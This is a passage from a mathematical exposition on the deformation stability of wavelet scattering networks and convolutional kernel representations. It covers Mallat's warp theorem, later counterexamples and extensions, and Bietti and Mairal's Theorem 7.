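Averaging the modulus still removes the beat. To recover it, Mallat filters the modulus with a second set of wavelets, and the one tuned to frequencies near 10 responds in proportion to a. A second modulus and a second average turn this response into an invariant feature. The second average also loses some variation, which a third set of wavelets recovers, and so on.

A path p = (λ₁, …, λₘ) lists the wavelets in the order of their use. The signal at the end of the path is

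U[p]x = | … | |x ⋆ ψ_λ₁| ⋆ ψ_λ₂ | … ⋆ ψ_λₘ |,

and the scattering feature is its local average,

S_J[p]x = U[p]x ⋆ φ_J.

The scattering transform S_J x consists of these features for all paths, including the empty path, whose feature is the blurred image x ⋆ φ_J. The squared norm of S_J x is the sum of the squared norms of the features.

This is a convolutional network whose layers alternate filtering with a simple nonlinearity, the modulus. Unlike most convolutional networks, it has fixed filters and produces output at every layer. The number of paths grows quickly with depth, but the modulus moves energy (squared norm) towards lower frequencies, so the paths that matter are mostly those along which the frequency falls. In a one-dimensional test on a single spike, Mallat found more than 99.5% of the energy on such paths. With three scales and eight directions, keeping only these paths up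 to length two gives 217 features at each position: one from the empty path, 24 from paths of length one and 192 from paths of length two.

The longer paths carry information that the first layer lacks. Bruna and Mallat show two very different images with the same features of length one. The images' features of length two differ because the wavelet responses are concentrated in a few places in one image and spread out in the other.

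### Noise and lost energy

The scattering transform never increases distances, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let U_J x be the output of one layer, which consists of x ⋆ φ_J and all the moduli |x ⋆ ψ_λ|. Any two complex numbers satisfy ||a| − |b|| ≤ |a − b|, and W_J is linear and preserves the norm, so

‖U_J x − U_J y‖ ≤ ‖W_J x − W_J y‖ = ‖x − y‖.

Now let Dₙ be the distance between the signals U[p]x and U[p]y over all paths of length n, and let sₙ be the distance between their local averages. One more layer turns the signals of length n into those averages and the signals of length n + 1. Hence

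sₙ² + Dₙ₊₁² ≤ Dₙ².

Adding these inequalities for n = 0, 1, 2, … cancels the intermediate terms and leaves

‖S_J x − S_J y‖² = s₀² + s₁² + s₂² + … ≤ D₀² = ‖x − y‖².

Setting y = 0 turns each inequality into an equality. After m layers, the squared norm of x equals the squared norm of all the features so far plus the energy passed to deeper layers. If this remaining energy tends to zero as m grows, then ‖S_J x‖ = ‖x‖, which rules out the representation that sends everything to zero.

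Mallat proves that the energy does die out if the wavelet is admissible. The condition is technical. There must be a frequency η and a function ρ ≥ 0, with ρ̂(0) = 1 and |ρ̂(ω)| ≤ |φ̂(2ω)|, for which

Ψ̂(ω) = |ρ̂(ω − η)|² − Σ k (1 − |ρ̂(2^(−k)(ω − η))|²),  summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …,

makes the following number positive:

α = inf Σ Ψ̂(λ⁻¹ω) |ψ̂(λ⁻¹ω)|².

The sum runs over all scales and rotations λ, and the infimum (the greatest lower bound) is taken over frequencies with 1 ≤ |ω| ≤ 2. Roughly, a wavelet qualifies if its frequency band looks like that of an averaging filter shifted to η.

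In the proof, the average frequency of the energy still propagating through the network falls by nearly α/2 octaves per layer, until the averaging window captures that energy. For a one-dimensional cubic spline wavelet α is 0.2766, so the proof guarantees a drop of about one octave every seven layers. For actual images and sounds the energy decays much faster, and it is negligible on paths longer than three layers. But no fixed depth is enough to capture nearly all the energy of every signal. Getter and Trapasso report a proof that the energy can decay arbitrarily slowly, as well as later work that proves norm preservation under much weaker conditions on the wavelet.

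### The theorem

Mallat's main result, Theorem 2.12, bounds how far a warp can move the features. In the version for networks of limited depth, S_J contains only the paths of length below m, and

‖S_J L_τ x − S_J x‖ ≤ C · m · ‖x‖ · K(τ),

K(τ) = 2^(−J) ‖τ‖∞ + ‖∇τ‖∞ · max( log(‖Δτ‖∞ / ‖∇τ‖∞), 1 ) + ‖Hτ‖∞.

This bound holds for every square-integrable x and every twice continuously differentiable field τ with ‖∇τ‖∞ ≤ 1/2. The largest displacement ‖τ‖∞ and the deformation size ‖∇τ‖∞ are defined as before. ‖Δτ‖∞ is the largest value of |τ(u) − τ(v)|, the difference between the displacements of two points u and v. Hτ is the array of second derivatives of τ, and ‖Hτ‖∞ is its largest norm, which measures how abruptly the stretching changes from place to place. The constant C depends on the filters and the dimension, but not on x, τ or J. Because so little energy reaches paths longer than three,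 Mallat uses m = 4 in practice.

The three parts of K(τ) are a shift term, a stretching term and a bending term. For the 32 × 32 image and the warps considered earlier, with an 8-pixel window (J = 3), natural logarithms, and displacements counted only inside the frame, they come to:

| Warp | Shift term | Stretching term | Bending term | K(τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by 1 pixel | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
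| Enlargement by about 5% | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Rotation by 10° | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0 | 1.16 |
| Ripple of 1 pixel, wavelength 16 pixels | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.92 |

The ripple with a wavelength of 5 pixels has a deformation size of 1.26, so the theorem does not cover it.

Doubling the window halves the shift term. Mallat proves separately that, for a given image and any fixed shift, the change in the features tends to zero as the window grows without limit. A wider window discards more information about where things are, so the choice of J depends on how much shift invariance the task needs.

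Much of the shift term is also predictable. To a first approximation, the features at u change by −τ(u) · ∇S_J x(u), as they would if the image around u had shifted without deforming. Mallat proves that subtracting this prediction replaces the shift term with one proportional to 2^(−2J)‖τ‖∞², which lowers it from 0.49 to 0.24 for the rotation in the table. When K(τ) is small, one can also use this approximation to estimate the displacement field from the features of two images, such as consecutive video frames.

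The logarithm is a minor nuisance. It can be replaced by max(J, 1), and for images that fit inside a fixed frame it is at most the logarithm of the frame's size, up to a constant. If in addition 2^J ≥ ‖τ‖∞/‖∇τ‖∞, the bound simplifies to

‖S_J L_τ x − S_J x‖ ≤ C · m · ‖x‖ · (‖∇τ‖∞ + ‖Hτ‖∞),

where C now depends on the frame. This is the deformation stability that the Fourier modulus lacks, with second derivatives added.

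A bigger problem is that Mallat proves that C exists but does not compute it, except for the shift term, where it is at most 2^d‖∇φ‖₁ in d dimensions (‖∇φ‖₁ is the integral of |∇φ|, where φ is the averaging window at unit scale). By the triangle inequality, any norm-preserving representation already satisfies a bound of about 2‖x‖ when the warp leaves the image's norm roughly unchanged. For the 5% enlargement with m = 4, the theorem gives 1.33 · C · ‖x‖, which is an improvement only if C is below about 1.5. So the theorem describes how the change shrinks as the warp shrinks, but nobody can use it to calculate a useful limit for a particular warp. Chung (2026), in *Random Dyadic Shift Scattering*, shows that the constant in one warp bound is at most 10.4, but for a different, one-dimensional network.

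### Why the bound holds

The proof compares two orders of work, warping the image before computing the features and computing the features before warping them:

S_J L_τ x − S_J x = (L_τ S_J x − S_J x) + (S_J L_τ x − L_τ S_J x).

The first bracket is the effect of warping features that are already local averages over windows of width 2^J. Because this averaging makes the features smooth, moving them by at most ‖τ‖∞ changes them by at most a constant times 2^(−J)‖τ‖∞ · ‖x‖, which gives the shift term.

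The second bracket is the commutator [S_J, L_τ] = S_J L_τ − L_τ S_J, which measures how much the order of scattering and warping matters. Mallat moves the warp through the network one layer at a time. Each exchange produces an error, which later layers cannot enlarge because they are nonexpansive. The signals entering a layer have a combined norm of at most ‖x‖, so m layers contribute at most m · ‖x‖ times the error of a single layer, which explains the factor m. Within a layer, the modulus commutes with the warp, so only the commutator of the wavelet transform, [W_J, L_τ], contributes to the error.

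A wavelet of frequency 2^j is about 2^(−j) wide. The displacement varies by at most 2^(−j)‖∇τ‖∞ over that distance, so the warp distorts the wavelet by at most a fraction ‖∇τ‖∞ of its width, whatever its scale. The error at any single scale is therefore at most a constant times ‖∇τ‖∞ · ‖x‖. No such argument works for Fourier waves, which extend across the whole plane.

But there are infinitely many scales, so adding up the same bound for each would give an infinite total. Most of the technical work in the proof goes into avoiding this, using separate arguments for wide, medium and narrow wavelets.

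Differences in displacement never exceed ‖Δτ‖∞, so they are small compared with wavelets wider than ‖Δτ‖∞/‖∇τ‖∞. The errors for these wavelets shrink geometrically as the wavelets get wider, so their sum is finite. About log(‖Δτ‖∞/‖∇τ‖∞) octaves lie between one unit of length and that width, and each contributes up to a constant times ‖∇τ‖∞, which produces the logarithm.

Infinitely many wavelets are narrower than one unit. Across each one the warp is almost linear, and the error from treating it as linear is at most a constant times 2^(−j)‖Hτ‖∞, which again has a finite sum. The errors from the linear part do not shrink with j, but they belong to different frequency bands and barely overlap. Their total is therefore below a constant times ‖∇τ‖∞ + ‖Hτ‖∞ by Cotlar's lemma, which bounds sums of nearly independent operators.

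A much easier bound exists for smooth images. Getter and Trapasso cite a proof that ‖L_τ x − x‖ ≤ 2‖τ‖∞‖∇x‖ for small warps, and the same bound holds for any nonexpansive representation, even the raw pixels. But this bound grows with the steepness of the edges and with the displacement, so a pure shift alone can make it large. Mallat's theorem uses the structure of the filters to get a bound that does not depend on how steep the edges are. One term still grows with the displacement, but the factor 2^(−J) makes it small when the averaging window is wide. Getter and Trapasso write that, as far as they know, Mallat's theorem is still the only one of its kind to cover scattering networks of any depth under warps of the plane. It requires wavelet-shaped bands and fairly smooth warps.

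### A rescaling must change the features

No representation that preserves the norm can do better than a change proportional to ‖∇τ‖∞, at least for rescalings. The warp τ(u) = su, with s between 0 and 1, enlarges a picture without altering its brightness, so the norm of a two-dimensional image grows to ‖x‖/(1 − s). The norm of the features grows with it, and the triangle inequality gives

‖S_J L_τ x − S_J x‖ ≥ ‖x‖/(1 − s) − ‖x‖ > s‖x‖.

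An enlargement with s = 0.01 must therefore move the features by more than 1% of ‖x‖. The upper bound is also proportional to s, so the theorem has the right rate for these warps. But this argument relies only on the larger picture having more energy, so the lower bound would disappear if one divided the features by their norm.

Mallat also measured how much the features of a one-dimensional wave packet change when it is rescaled by 10% (|s| = 0.1). The Fourier modulus moved by 13.5 · |s| · ‖x‖, or 1.35‖x‖, and the scattering features by 1.5 · |s| · ‖x‖, or 0.15‖x‖. Only the Fourier constant grows with the packet's frequency. The 1.5 comes from a single signal, so it is not an estimate of the worst-case C. In the same experiment, two high-frequency packets close together gave features very different from those of the single rescaled packet. One wavelet band cannot separate the two frequencies,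 but their beat appears in the second layer.

### Pixels and labels

The theorem is about functions on a continuous plane, with detail at every scale. A program that warps a grid of pixels has to interpolate, and the image y that it produces is not exactly L_τ x. Nonexpansiveness helps here, because it allows one to add the interpolation error to the bound:

‖S_J y − S_J x‖ ≤ ‖y − L_τ x‖ + C · m · ‖x‖ · K(τ).

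The extra term is usually small for a photograph but can be large for a pattern as fine as the one-pixel checkerboard. The filters on a pixel grid also differ from the ideal ones. To avoid aliasing, in which fine detail shows up as a false coarse pattern, Bruna and Mallat capture only frequencies up to π radians per pixel. This loses little, since most natural images have negligible energy beyond that. The checkerboard has a frequency of √2 · π, so their filters mostly fail to capture it.

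Even if C were known and interpolation were perfect, the theorem would bound only the change in the features. A guarantee about the predicted label also needs a bound on how fast the classifier's scores change with the features, which Bietti and Mairal's kernel theory provides.

### Rotations and other groups

The theorem is poorly suited to rotations. The 30° rotations in the experiments of Engstrom and colleagues have a deformation size of 0.52, just over the limit of 1/2. Mallat notes that the theorem extends to all warps with ‖∇τ‖∞ below 1 if one multiplies C by (1 − ‖∇τ‖∞)^(−d), which is about 4.3 for a 30° rotation of an image. The bound still grows with the angle, however, so it is not enough for tasks that require exact invariance to rotation.

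The scattering features change predictably when the image rotates. In a network with eight directions spaced 22.5° apart, rotating the image by 22.5° moves the feature for the path with directions 0° and 45° to the path with directions 22.5° and 67.5°. All directions turn by the same angle, so the difference between the path's two directions stays at 45°. For each pattern of relative directions, the features form a function of one angle, and rotating the image shifts this function around a circle.

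Averaging over the circle would make the features invariant, but it would also discard how they vary with angle. The cascade solved this problem for positions, and Mallat solves it for angles in the same way, with a second scattering transform. This transform filters the function with wavelets that wrap around the circle, takes the modulus, repeats, and averages over all angles only at the end.

The construction works for any compact Lie group, which is a group of smoothly varying transformations with a finite total volume. Rotations in any number of dimensions qualify, while shifts of the plane do not, because they can be arbitrarily long. For a function h on the group G, convolution with a wavelet ψ̃ becomes

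h ⋆ ψ̃(r) = ∫ h(g) ψ̃(g⁻¹r) dg,

where the integral weights all parts of the group equally. The proof of invariance is short. Each filter and each modulus commutes with the action of the group, so transforming h by a group element can only transform the output in the same way. But the output is an average over the whole group and therefore a constant, which the transformation leaves as it is.

Mallat proves that combining the two transforms gives x(u) and x(g⁻¹(u − c)) the same features for every rotation g and every shift c, when the spatial window grows without limit and the final average covers all rotations. The combined transform is nonexpansive because each of its two stages is. For images in the plane, where the rotation group is a circle, it also preserves the norm, provided that the wavelets on the circle come from an admissible wavelet on the line. The warp theorem also holds on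 the circle, where a warp turns different angles by slightly different amounts. For other compact groups, the proof of warp stability needs extra assumptions about how smooth and concentrated the wavelets are, and norm preservation does not follow directly from the argument for the plane.

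## Where the scattering guarantee fails

Mallat's Theorem 2.12 assumes that the displacement field is twice differentiable and that the filters are wavelets. Later work shows how far each assumption can be relaxed before small warps change the features greatly.

### Rough displacement fields

Hölder classes grade functions by smoothness, including degrees of smoothness between whole numbers. For γ between 0 and 1, a bounded field τ belongs to the class C^γ if some constant B satisfies

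|τ(u) − τ(v)| ≤ B · |u − v|^γ

for all points u and v. For γ between 1 and 2, τ must be differentiable and ∇τ must satisfy this inequality with exponent γ − 1. A displacement that behaves like |u|^1.5 near zero, for example, belongs to C^1.5. Its second derivative is infinite at zero, so Mallat's theorem does not cover it.

Nicola and Trapasso (2022), in *Stability of the Scattering Transform for Deformations with Minimal Regularity*, proved that the guarantee still holds for every γ above 1. Their bound keeps Mallat's shift and stretching terms but replaces the bending term with the largest value of |∇τ(u) − ∇τ(v)| / |u − v|^(γ−1).

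Below 1 they have a counterexample, on a line. Take a smooth signal x that equals u between 0 and 2π, and warp it with

τ(u) = −(A/N) · sin(Nu) · φ(u),

where φ is a smooth bump on the same interval and A is small enough to keep the slope of τ below 1/2. On the ramp, the warped signal is

x(u − τ(u)) = u + (A/N) · sin(Nu) · φ(u).

The warp adds a ripple of frequency N to the ramp. For large N, almost no wavelet responds to both, so the features of the warped signal are nearly the sum of the ramp's features and the ripple's features. Because scattering preserves the norm, the features must change by at least a constant times 1/N.

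With N fixed, let xₙ(u) = 2^(n/2) x(2ⁿu) and τₙ(u) = 2^(−n) τ(2ⁿu), which squeezes the signal and the warp horizontally by a factor of 2ⁿ. The norm of the signal and the slope of the warp stay the same, and the change in the features stays above a fixed positive constant for every n and every window size. But the largest displacement halves each time n increases by 1, and the C^γ norm of τₙ is at most a constant times 2^(−n(1−γ)). For γ below 1, this bound tends to zero as n grows, so no estimate of the form C · ‖τ‖_{C^γ} · ‖x‖ can hold.

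Calling this counterexample "rough" is slightly misleading, because every field in it is infinitely smooth. The failure comes from measuring size in C^0.5, where a field can be tiny and still have slopes near 1/2. Mallat's theorem applies to each of these warps, but its bending term doubles at every step.

The case γ = 1 is open. It includes fields with a crease, such as 0.3|u|, and mesh warps that move the corners of triangles and interpolate linearly inside them. Nicola and Trapasso expect the bound

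‖S_J L_τ x − S_J x‖ ≤ C · (2^(−J)‖τ‖∞ + ‖∇τ‖∞) · ‖x‖,

but they describe a proof as out of reach. They come close for signals with no frequencies above some limit R. There the stretching term picks up a factor (1 + 2^J R)^ε, where ε can be any positive number, and the shift term picks up a logarithm. This result rests on an assumption about how slowly a certain norm grows with R, which they can verify only in one dimension.

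An attacker may also choose a field that isn't smooth. Suppose an image consists of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide. If each black pixel takes the value of the white pixel on its left and the white pixels stay put, the image becomes uniformly white, although nothing has moved by more than a pixel. A representation that keeps the information in an image should change in response, and a person would notice the difference too.

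In an earlier paper, Nicola and Trapasso (2021), in *On the Stability of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, worked out what remains true for such fields. If s is the size of the finest detail in a two-dimensional image x, every nonexpansive representation Φ satisfies

‖Φ(L_τ x) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ C · (‖τ‖∞ / s) · ‖x‖.

The displacement must therefore be small compared with the size of the detail in the image. They show that this rate is sharp even for wavelet scattering, so its carefully chosen filters do not improve the worst case. For random jitter, they also bound the average squared change in the features by a constant times the mean squared displacement, provided the images are smooth enough.

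ADef's deformation fields are smooth, but the attack does not keep ‖∇τ‖∞ below 1/2, so it can produce deformations that Mallat's theorem does not cover.

### Guarantees inherited from the input

The last bound holds for every nonexpansive map because its proof doesn't depend on the network's internal structure. Wiatowski and Bölcskei (2015), in *A Mathematical Theory of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Feature Extraction*, had already used this approach to extend Mallat's theory to much more ordinary networks. Their theory allows almost any filters, including learned or random ones, and the filters can differ between layers. It also allows the usual nonlinearities and several kinds of pooling (combining or discarding neighbouring values), but not max-pooling. The main condition is that the filters are scaled so that no layer increases distances.

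The argument is short. Follow the image as the warp grows from nothing to τ:

x(u − τ(u)) − x(u) = −∫₀¹ τ(u) · ∇x(u − tτ(u)) dt.

At each t, the integrand is at most ‖τ‖∞ times the gradient of x at a displaced point. Displacing the points can stretch parts of the image, but for ‖∇τ‖∞ ≤ 1/2 in two dimensions this at most doubles the norm. Hence ‖L_τ x − x‖ ≤ 2‖τ‖∞‖∇x‖. If x is band-limited, with no frequencies above R radians per pixel, then ‖∇x‖ ≤ R‖x‖, and for any nonexpansive Φ

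‖Φ(L_τ x) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ ‖L_τ x − x‖ ≤ 2R · ‖τ‖∞ · ‖x‖.

For a very blurry image whose shortest wavelength is 60 pixels, R is about 0.1, and a warp of one pixel moves the features by at most 0.21‖x‖. For detail with a wavelength of two pixels, R is π and the bound is 6.3‖x‖, which is useless because the triangle inequality alone gives a bound of about 2‖x‖.

In *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations*, Bietti and Mairal object that these guarantees do not improve on the stability the signal already has. They are right, because the raw pixels satisfy the same inequality, and so does the Fourier modulus, even though it is unstable to warps. Since the bound holds for both scattering and the Fourier modulus, it is not evidence for either architecture.

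Wiatowski and Bölcskei present this generality as a strength: anyone who proves a bound for a new class of signals gets the bound for the network free. Their result on shifts also does depend on the architecture. If layer k pools by a factor S_k, a shift by t changes the features of layer n by at most a constant times

|t| · ‖x‖ / (S₁ · S₂ · … · Sₙ).

Pooling by a factor of 2 in each of five layers divides the effect of a shift by 32. Without pooling, the features move along with the image, however deep the network is.

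The dependence on R is a problem for photographs, since a sharp edge contains arbitrarily high frequencies. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks on Cartoon Functions* (2016) therefore extends the approach to cartoon functions, which are smooth regions separated by sharp, curved edges. For example, a white disc with a radius of 10 pixels on a black background has a norm of about 17.7. Shifting it by one pixel flips the values in an area of about 40 pixels, so the change has norm 6.3, or 36% of ‖x‖. Shifting it by a quarter of a pixel flips about 10 pixels, a change of 18%. The change goes to zero with the displacement, but only as its square root.

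Sobolev norms fill in the cases between a sharp edge and a smooth image. The norm ‖x‖_{H^s} weights each frequency ω by (1 + |ω|²)^(s/2) before taking the ordinary norm, so a larger s penalises fine detail more heavily. For s between 0 and 1, Getter and Trapasso prove that every nonexpansive map satisfies

‖Φ(L_τ x) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ C · ‖τ‖∞^s · ‖x‖_{H^s}

when the displacement and ‖∇τ‖∞ are small. No better exponent is possible for the raw pixels, even for plain shifts. An ideal edge has a finite norm only for s below 1/2, which fits the disc.

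People still use the inherited argument for new architectures. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Based on the Special Affine Fourier Transform* (Ramakrishnan and Varrier, 2026) applies it to networks built on a family of transforms that includes the Fourier and Fresnel transforms, again for band-limited and cartoon signals.

### Channels thinner than wavelets

Curvelets and shearlets are natural filters for a scattering network because they pick out the direction of an edge more finely than wavelets do and need fewer coefficients to describe a curved edge. *The Stability Landscape in Wave-Packet Scattering*, which Getter and Trapasso posted in July 2026, shows that this extra precision has a drawback.

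The filters are described by the shape of their channels, the patches of the frequency plane to which they respond. A channel at distance 2^j from the origin is about 2^(αj) long in the radial direction and about 2^(βj) wide across it, with 0 ≤ β ≤ α ≤ 1. The width determines how smooth an image must be for the features to be stable.

| Filters | α | β | Sobolev smoothness needed, 1 − β |
|---|---|---|---|
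| Gabor (channels of constant size) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wave atoms | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Curvelets | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Wavelets | 1 | 1 | outside this theorem; Mallat's applies |

(The theorems cover filters that fit these shapes and meet some further conditions, and not automatically every filter that goes by one of these names.)

Rotating an image by a small angle ε, in radians, also rotates its frequencies, so a wave packet at frequency 2^j moves sideways by about ε · 2^j. To leave a channel of width 2^(βj) it needs an angle of only about

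ε ≈ 2^(βj) / 2^j = 2^(−(1−β)j).

With β = 1/2 and a frequency of 1,024, the channel is about 32 wide and the angle is about 1.8°. At a frequency of a million, the angle is about 0.06°. A wavelet channel is about as wide as its frequency, so its angle does not shrink as the frequency grows.

To turn this into a theorem, Getter and Trapasso place a packet of norm 1 inside one channel, where the first scattering layer gives it a feature of fixed size. They then rotate the packet by an angle large enough, by a constant factor, to carry it out of every channel it originally touched. The original feature drops to exactly zero, so the features move by at least a fixed amount c, however high the frequency and however small the angle. Finally, they restrict the rotation to the neighbourhood of the packet and fade it out smoothly. The resulting warp is small in every derivative, whereas the slopes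 of the warps in the counterexample for rough fields never shrink.

Adding layers cannot remove this instability, because the first-layer features remain part of the output. The same instability appears when one compares warping before and after the linear filters, so the modulus does not cause it.

The argument also shows which images escape. A packet at frequency 2^j has an H^s norm of about 2^(sj), and the warp has size about 2^(−(1−β)j). If the features moved by at most a constant times the product of the two, they would move by at most a constant times

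2^((s − (1−β))j).

If the smoothness s is below 1 − β, this tends to zero, which contradicts the lower bound c. A guarantee proportional to the size of the warp is therefore impossible for such s.

At exactly that smoothness it becomes possible. For β < 1 and ‖∇τ‖∞ at most some fixed number below 1, Getter and Trapasso prove

‖S L_τ x − S x‖ ≤ C · (‖τ‖∞ + ‖∇τ‖∞) · ‖x‖_{H^(1−β)}.

Exchanging the order of warping and filtering multiplies the error by a factor of about 2^j / 2^(βj) at frequency 2^j, and the Sobolev norm weights that frequency by exactly this factor. Each layer shrinks the Sobolev norm of the signal it passes on by at least a fixed factor, so the errors from successive layers have a finite sum. Because the theorem makes a stronger assumption about the image, it needs no second derivatives of τ and covers the creased fields that are still an open problem for wavelets.

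The new theorem answers Bietti and Mairal's objection better than the inherited bounds do. For β = 1/2 and images with a finite H^(1/2) norm, the inherited argument bounds the change by a multiple of √‖τ‖∞, while the new theorem bounds it by a multiple of the size of the warp. Shrinking a warp by a factor of 100 shrinks the first bound by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of 100. For Gabor filters, with β = 0, both arguments need s = 1 and give the same rate, so the architecture does not improve the rate.

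Ideal edges have finite norms only for s below 1/2, so they just miss the threshold for curvelets. The positive theorem therefore excludes the cartoon images that curvelets handle efficiently. The problem is milder on a pixel grid. An image 224 pixels wide contains at most 112 cycles in each direction, so a channel with β = 1/2 is about 11 cycles wide. Ignoring constants, a packet must rotate by about 5° to leave the channel, which is a small rotation but not an arbitrarily small one.

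### Unlimited depth and many scales

Mallat's bound for m layers has the factor m · ‖x‖, which grows without limit as the network gets deeper. For unlimited depth, Mallat replaces it with the sum

‖U₀x‖ + ‖U₁x‖ + ‖U₂x‖ + …,

where ‖Uₙx‖² is the energy still travelling through the network after n layers. Energy that dies out too slowly makes this sum infinite, even if it does die out in the end. If the remaining energy falls like 1/n², for example, the norms fall like 1/n and their sum diverges.

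Führ and Getter (2024), in *Energy Propagation in Scattering Convolution Networks Can Be Arbitrarily Slow*, prove that this happens. Choose any sequence E₁ ≥ E₂ ≥ … of positive numbers that tends to zero, as slowly as you like. They construct a signal

x = Σ √(E_k − E_{k+1}) · x_k,  summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …,

in which each x_k is a packet of norm 1. Raising the frequency of a packet has the same effect on its energy as narrowing the band that the averaging filter captures, so a packet of high enough frequency still has at least half its energy after k layers. The packets sit in well-separated octaves, so each wavelet responds to at most one of them. After N layers, all packets from the Nth onwards still have half their energy or more, and the total is at least

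½ · (E_N − E_{N+1}) + ½ · (E_{N+1} − E_{N+2}) + … = ½ · E_N.

Adding even a faint copy of such a tail to a signal with a finite sum makes the sum infinite. Signals with an infinite sum, which the unlimited-depth theorem does not cover, therefore lie arbitrarily close to every square-integrable signal.

This matters little for photographs. Führ and Getter show that, with band-limited wavelets, the sum is finite whenever the integral of |x̂(ω)|² · ln^(2s)(e + |ω|) is finite for some s above 1. Any band-limited image satisfies this condition, and so does an ideal edge. The guarantee for a fixed number of layers does not require it.

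Gabor filters reverse the ranking: their scattering energy decays exponentially for every square-integrable signal, yet they need the smoothest images for stability to warps.

Adding the errors from all scales also gives a bound that grows with the number of scales. Chung studies this for a one-dimensional network that replaces convolutions with operations on a dyadic lattice, a grid of intervals whose lengths halve from one scale to the next. For smooth wavelets and twice differentiable warps, averaging the outputs over randomly shifted lattices makes the bound independent of the number of scales, because only a few scales then matter at any one frequency. With a single lattice and a uniform rescaling, the error grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of scales whenever a certain constant is positive. Chung computed positive values of this constant for two wavelets at three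 sizes of warp, but has not proved that it is positive in general. For the step-shaped Haar wavelet, the simplest one, independence from the number of scales under general warps is still a conjecture, supported by numerical tests.

### Changes to the domain

Scattering also exists for data that do not lie on a flat plane, such as measurements at network nodes or on a curved surface. Ramakrishnan and Varrier credit Chew and colleagues with a common framework on measure spaces (sets with a notion of volume) that covers directed and undirected graphs and many curved surfaces. A graph has no coordinates to bend, so the natural disturbance is a change to the graph itself, such as an extra connection or a different weight on an existing one. Graph wavelets are built from these connections, so the filters change even when the measurements stay the same. Stability then means that similar domains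 give similar features. This is useful for sensor networks with unreliable links, for example, but it does not bound the effect of warping a photograph, where the pixel grid stays fixed and the picture moves.

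## The stability theorem for convolutional kernels

Unlike a scattering network, whose filters are fixed, an ordinary classifier learns its filters from data. In *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations*, Bietti and Mairal prove a bound on the effect of warps that also covers learned filters. They put everything independent of the training data into a kernel, and everything learned into one function whose size they can bound. This separation also provides the step from features to labels that Mallat's theorem lacks.

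### Kernels and their function spaces

A kernel K(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are, and it equals an inner product of features:

K(x, x′) = ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩.

For points in the plane, K(z, z′) = (z · z′)² is a kernel with the features Φ(z) = (z₁², √2 z₁z₂, z₂²). A program can compute K without writing the features down, which matters when there are infinitely many of them. Distances between features also follow from K:

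‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖² = K(x, x) + K(x′, x′) − 2K(x, x′).

A predictor built from the kernel is a weighted sum of features, f(x) = ⟨w, Φ(x)⟩. All functions of this form make up the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), and the RKHS norm ‖f‖ is the length of the shortest w that produces f. In the example, the function z₁z₂ has w = (0, 1/√2, 0), so its norm is 0.71. If one identifies f with its shortest w, the formula becomes

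f(x) = ⟨f, Φ(x)⟩.

This is the reproducing property: evaluating f at x amounts to taking an inner product with the features of x.

### Patches, kernel mapping, pooling

Bietti and Mairal build their kernel in layers, and each layer has three steps. Patch extraction, P, collects the values in a small neighbourhood of every point. Kernel mapping, M, replaces each patch z by its features φ(z) for the kernel

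K(z, z′) = ‖z‖ ‖z′‖ q(c),

where c is the cosine of the angle between the two patches. The function q is a power series without negative coefficients, with q(1) = 1 and slope q′(1) = 1. One choice is q(c) = e^(c−1). Pooling, A, then averages the result over a Gaussian window of width σ_k, which usually grows exponentially from layer to layer. The full representation is

Φₙ(x) = Aₙ Mₙ Pₙ … A₁ M₁ P₁ A₀ x.

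The first operator, A₀, is a slight blur of width σ₀. It stands for the camera sensor, which averages the light over each pixel.

The conditions on q make the kernel mapping nonexpansive. The slope of q never exceeds its value at 1, so q(c) ≥ c and K(z, z′) ≥ ⟨z, z′⟩. Hence

‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² = ‖z‖² + ‖z′‖² − 2K(z, z′) ≤ ‖z − z′‖².

With q(c) = e^(c−1), two orthogonal patches of norm 1 are 1.41 apart before the mapping and 1.12 apart after it. Patch extraction preserves the norm and pooling cannot increase it, so Φₙ is nonexpansive too.

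Kernels that classify well often violate the slope condition. In their experiments, Bietti and Mairal use a q with slope 2.37, which lets each layer stretch distances by up to √2.37, or about 1.54. Two such layers multiply every bound below by 2.37. *Lipschitz bounds for integral kernels* (2026) notes that the exact stretching factor is known for only a limited number of kernels, and adds the Gaussian kernel and the kernel of a wide random network to them.

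The features φ(z) can have infinitely many components, so a practical version needs an approximation. A convolutional kernel network (CKN), which Mairal and colleagues introduced in 2014, picks p anchor patches z₁, …, z_p and projects φ(z) onto the space that their features span. The projection takes p numbers to describe:

ψ(z) = K_ZZ^(−1/2) · (K(z₁, z), …, K(z_p, z)),

where K_ZZ is the table of similarities between anchors. The program therefore compares each patch with p anchors, much as a convolutional layer compares it with p filters, then applies q and multiplies by a matrix. The anchors can come from unlabelled data, as *On Inductive Biases for Machine Learning in Data Constrained Settings* (2023) points out. A projection never increases distances, so the stability theorem also holds for CKNs.

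The projection loses some information about the image, but the full kernel representation in principle loses none, even after subsampling, provided that the patches around the sampled points cover the plane. But recovering the image requires undoing Gaussian blurs, which can magnify tiny errors enormously.

### Theorem 7

Suppose that the patches in layer k reach at most κσ_{k−1} from their centres, so that κ is the patch size relative to the previous pooling window. Then for every square-integrable image x and every warp with ‖∇τ‖∞ ≤ 1/2,

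‖Φₙ(L_τ x) − Φₙ(x)‖ ≤ ( C₁(1 + n) ‖∇τ‖∞ + (C₂/σₙ) ‖τ‖∞ ) · ‖x‖.

Like Mallat's, the proof moves the warp through the network one layer at a time. Kernel mapping commutes with the warp, as the modulus does, so errors arise only where the network combines values from different points. It does this in each of the n patch extractions, taken together with the pooling before it, and in the final pooling. Exchanging the order of the warp and each of these n + 1 operations adds an error of at most C₁‖∇τ‖∞ · ‖x‖. Warping the final features then adds the shift term, (C₂/σₙ)‖τ‖∞ · ‖x‖, as in Mallat's proof.

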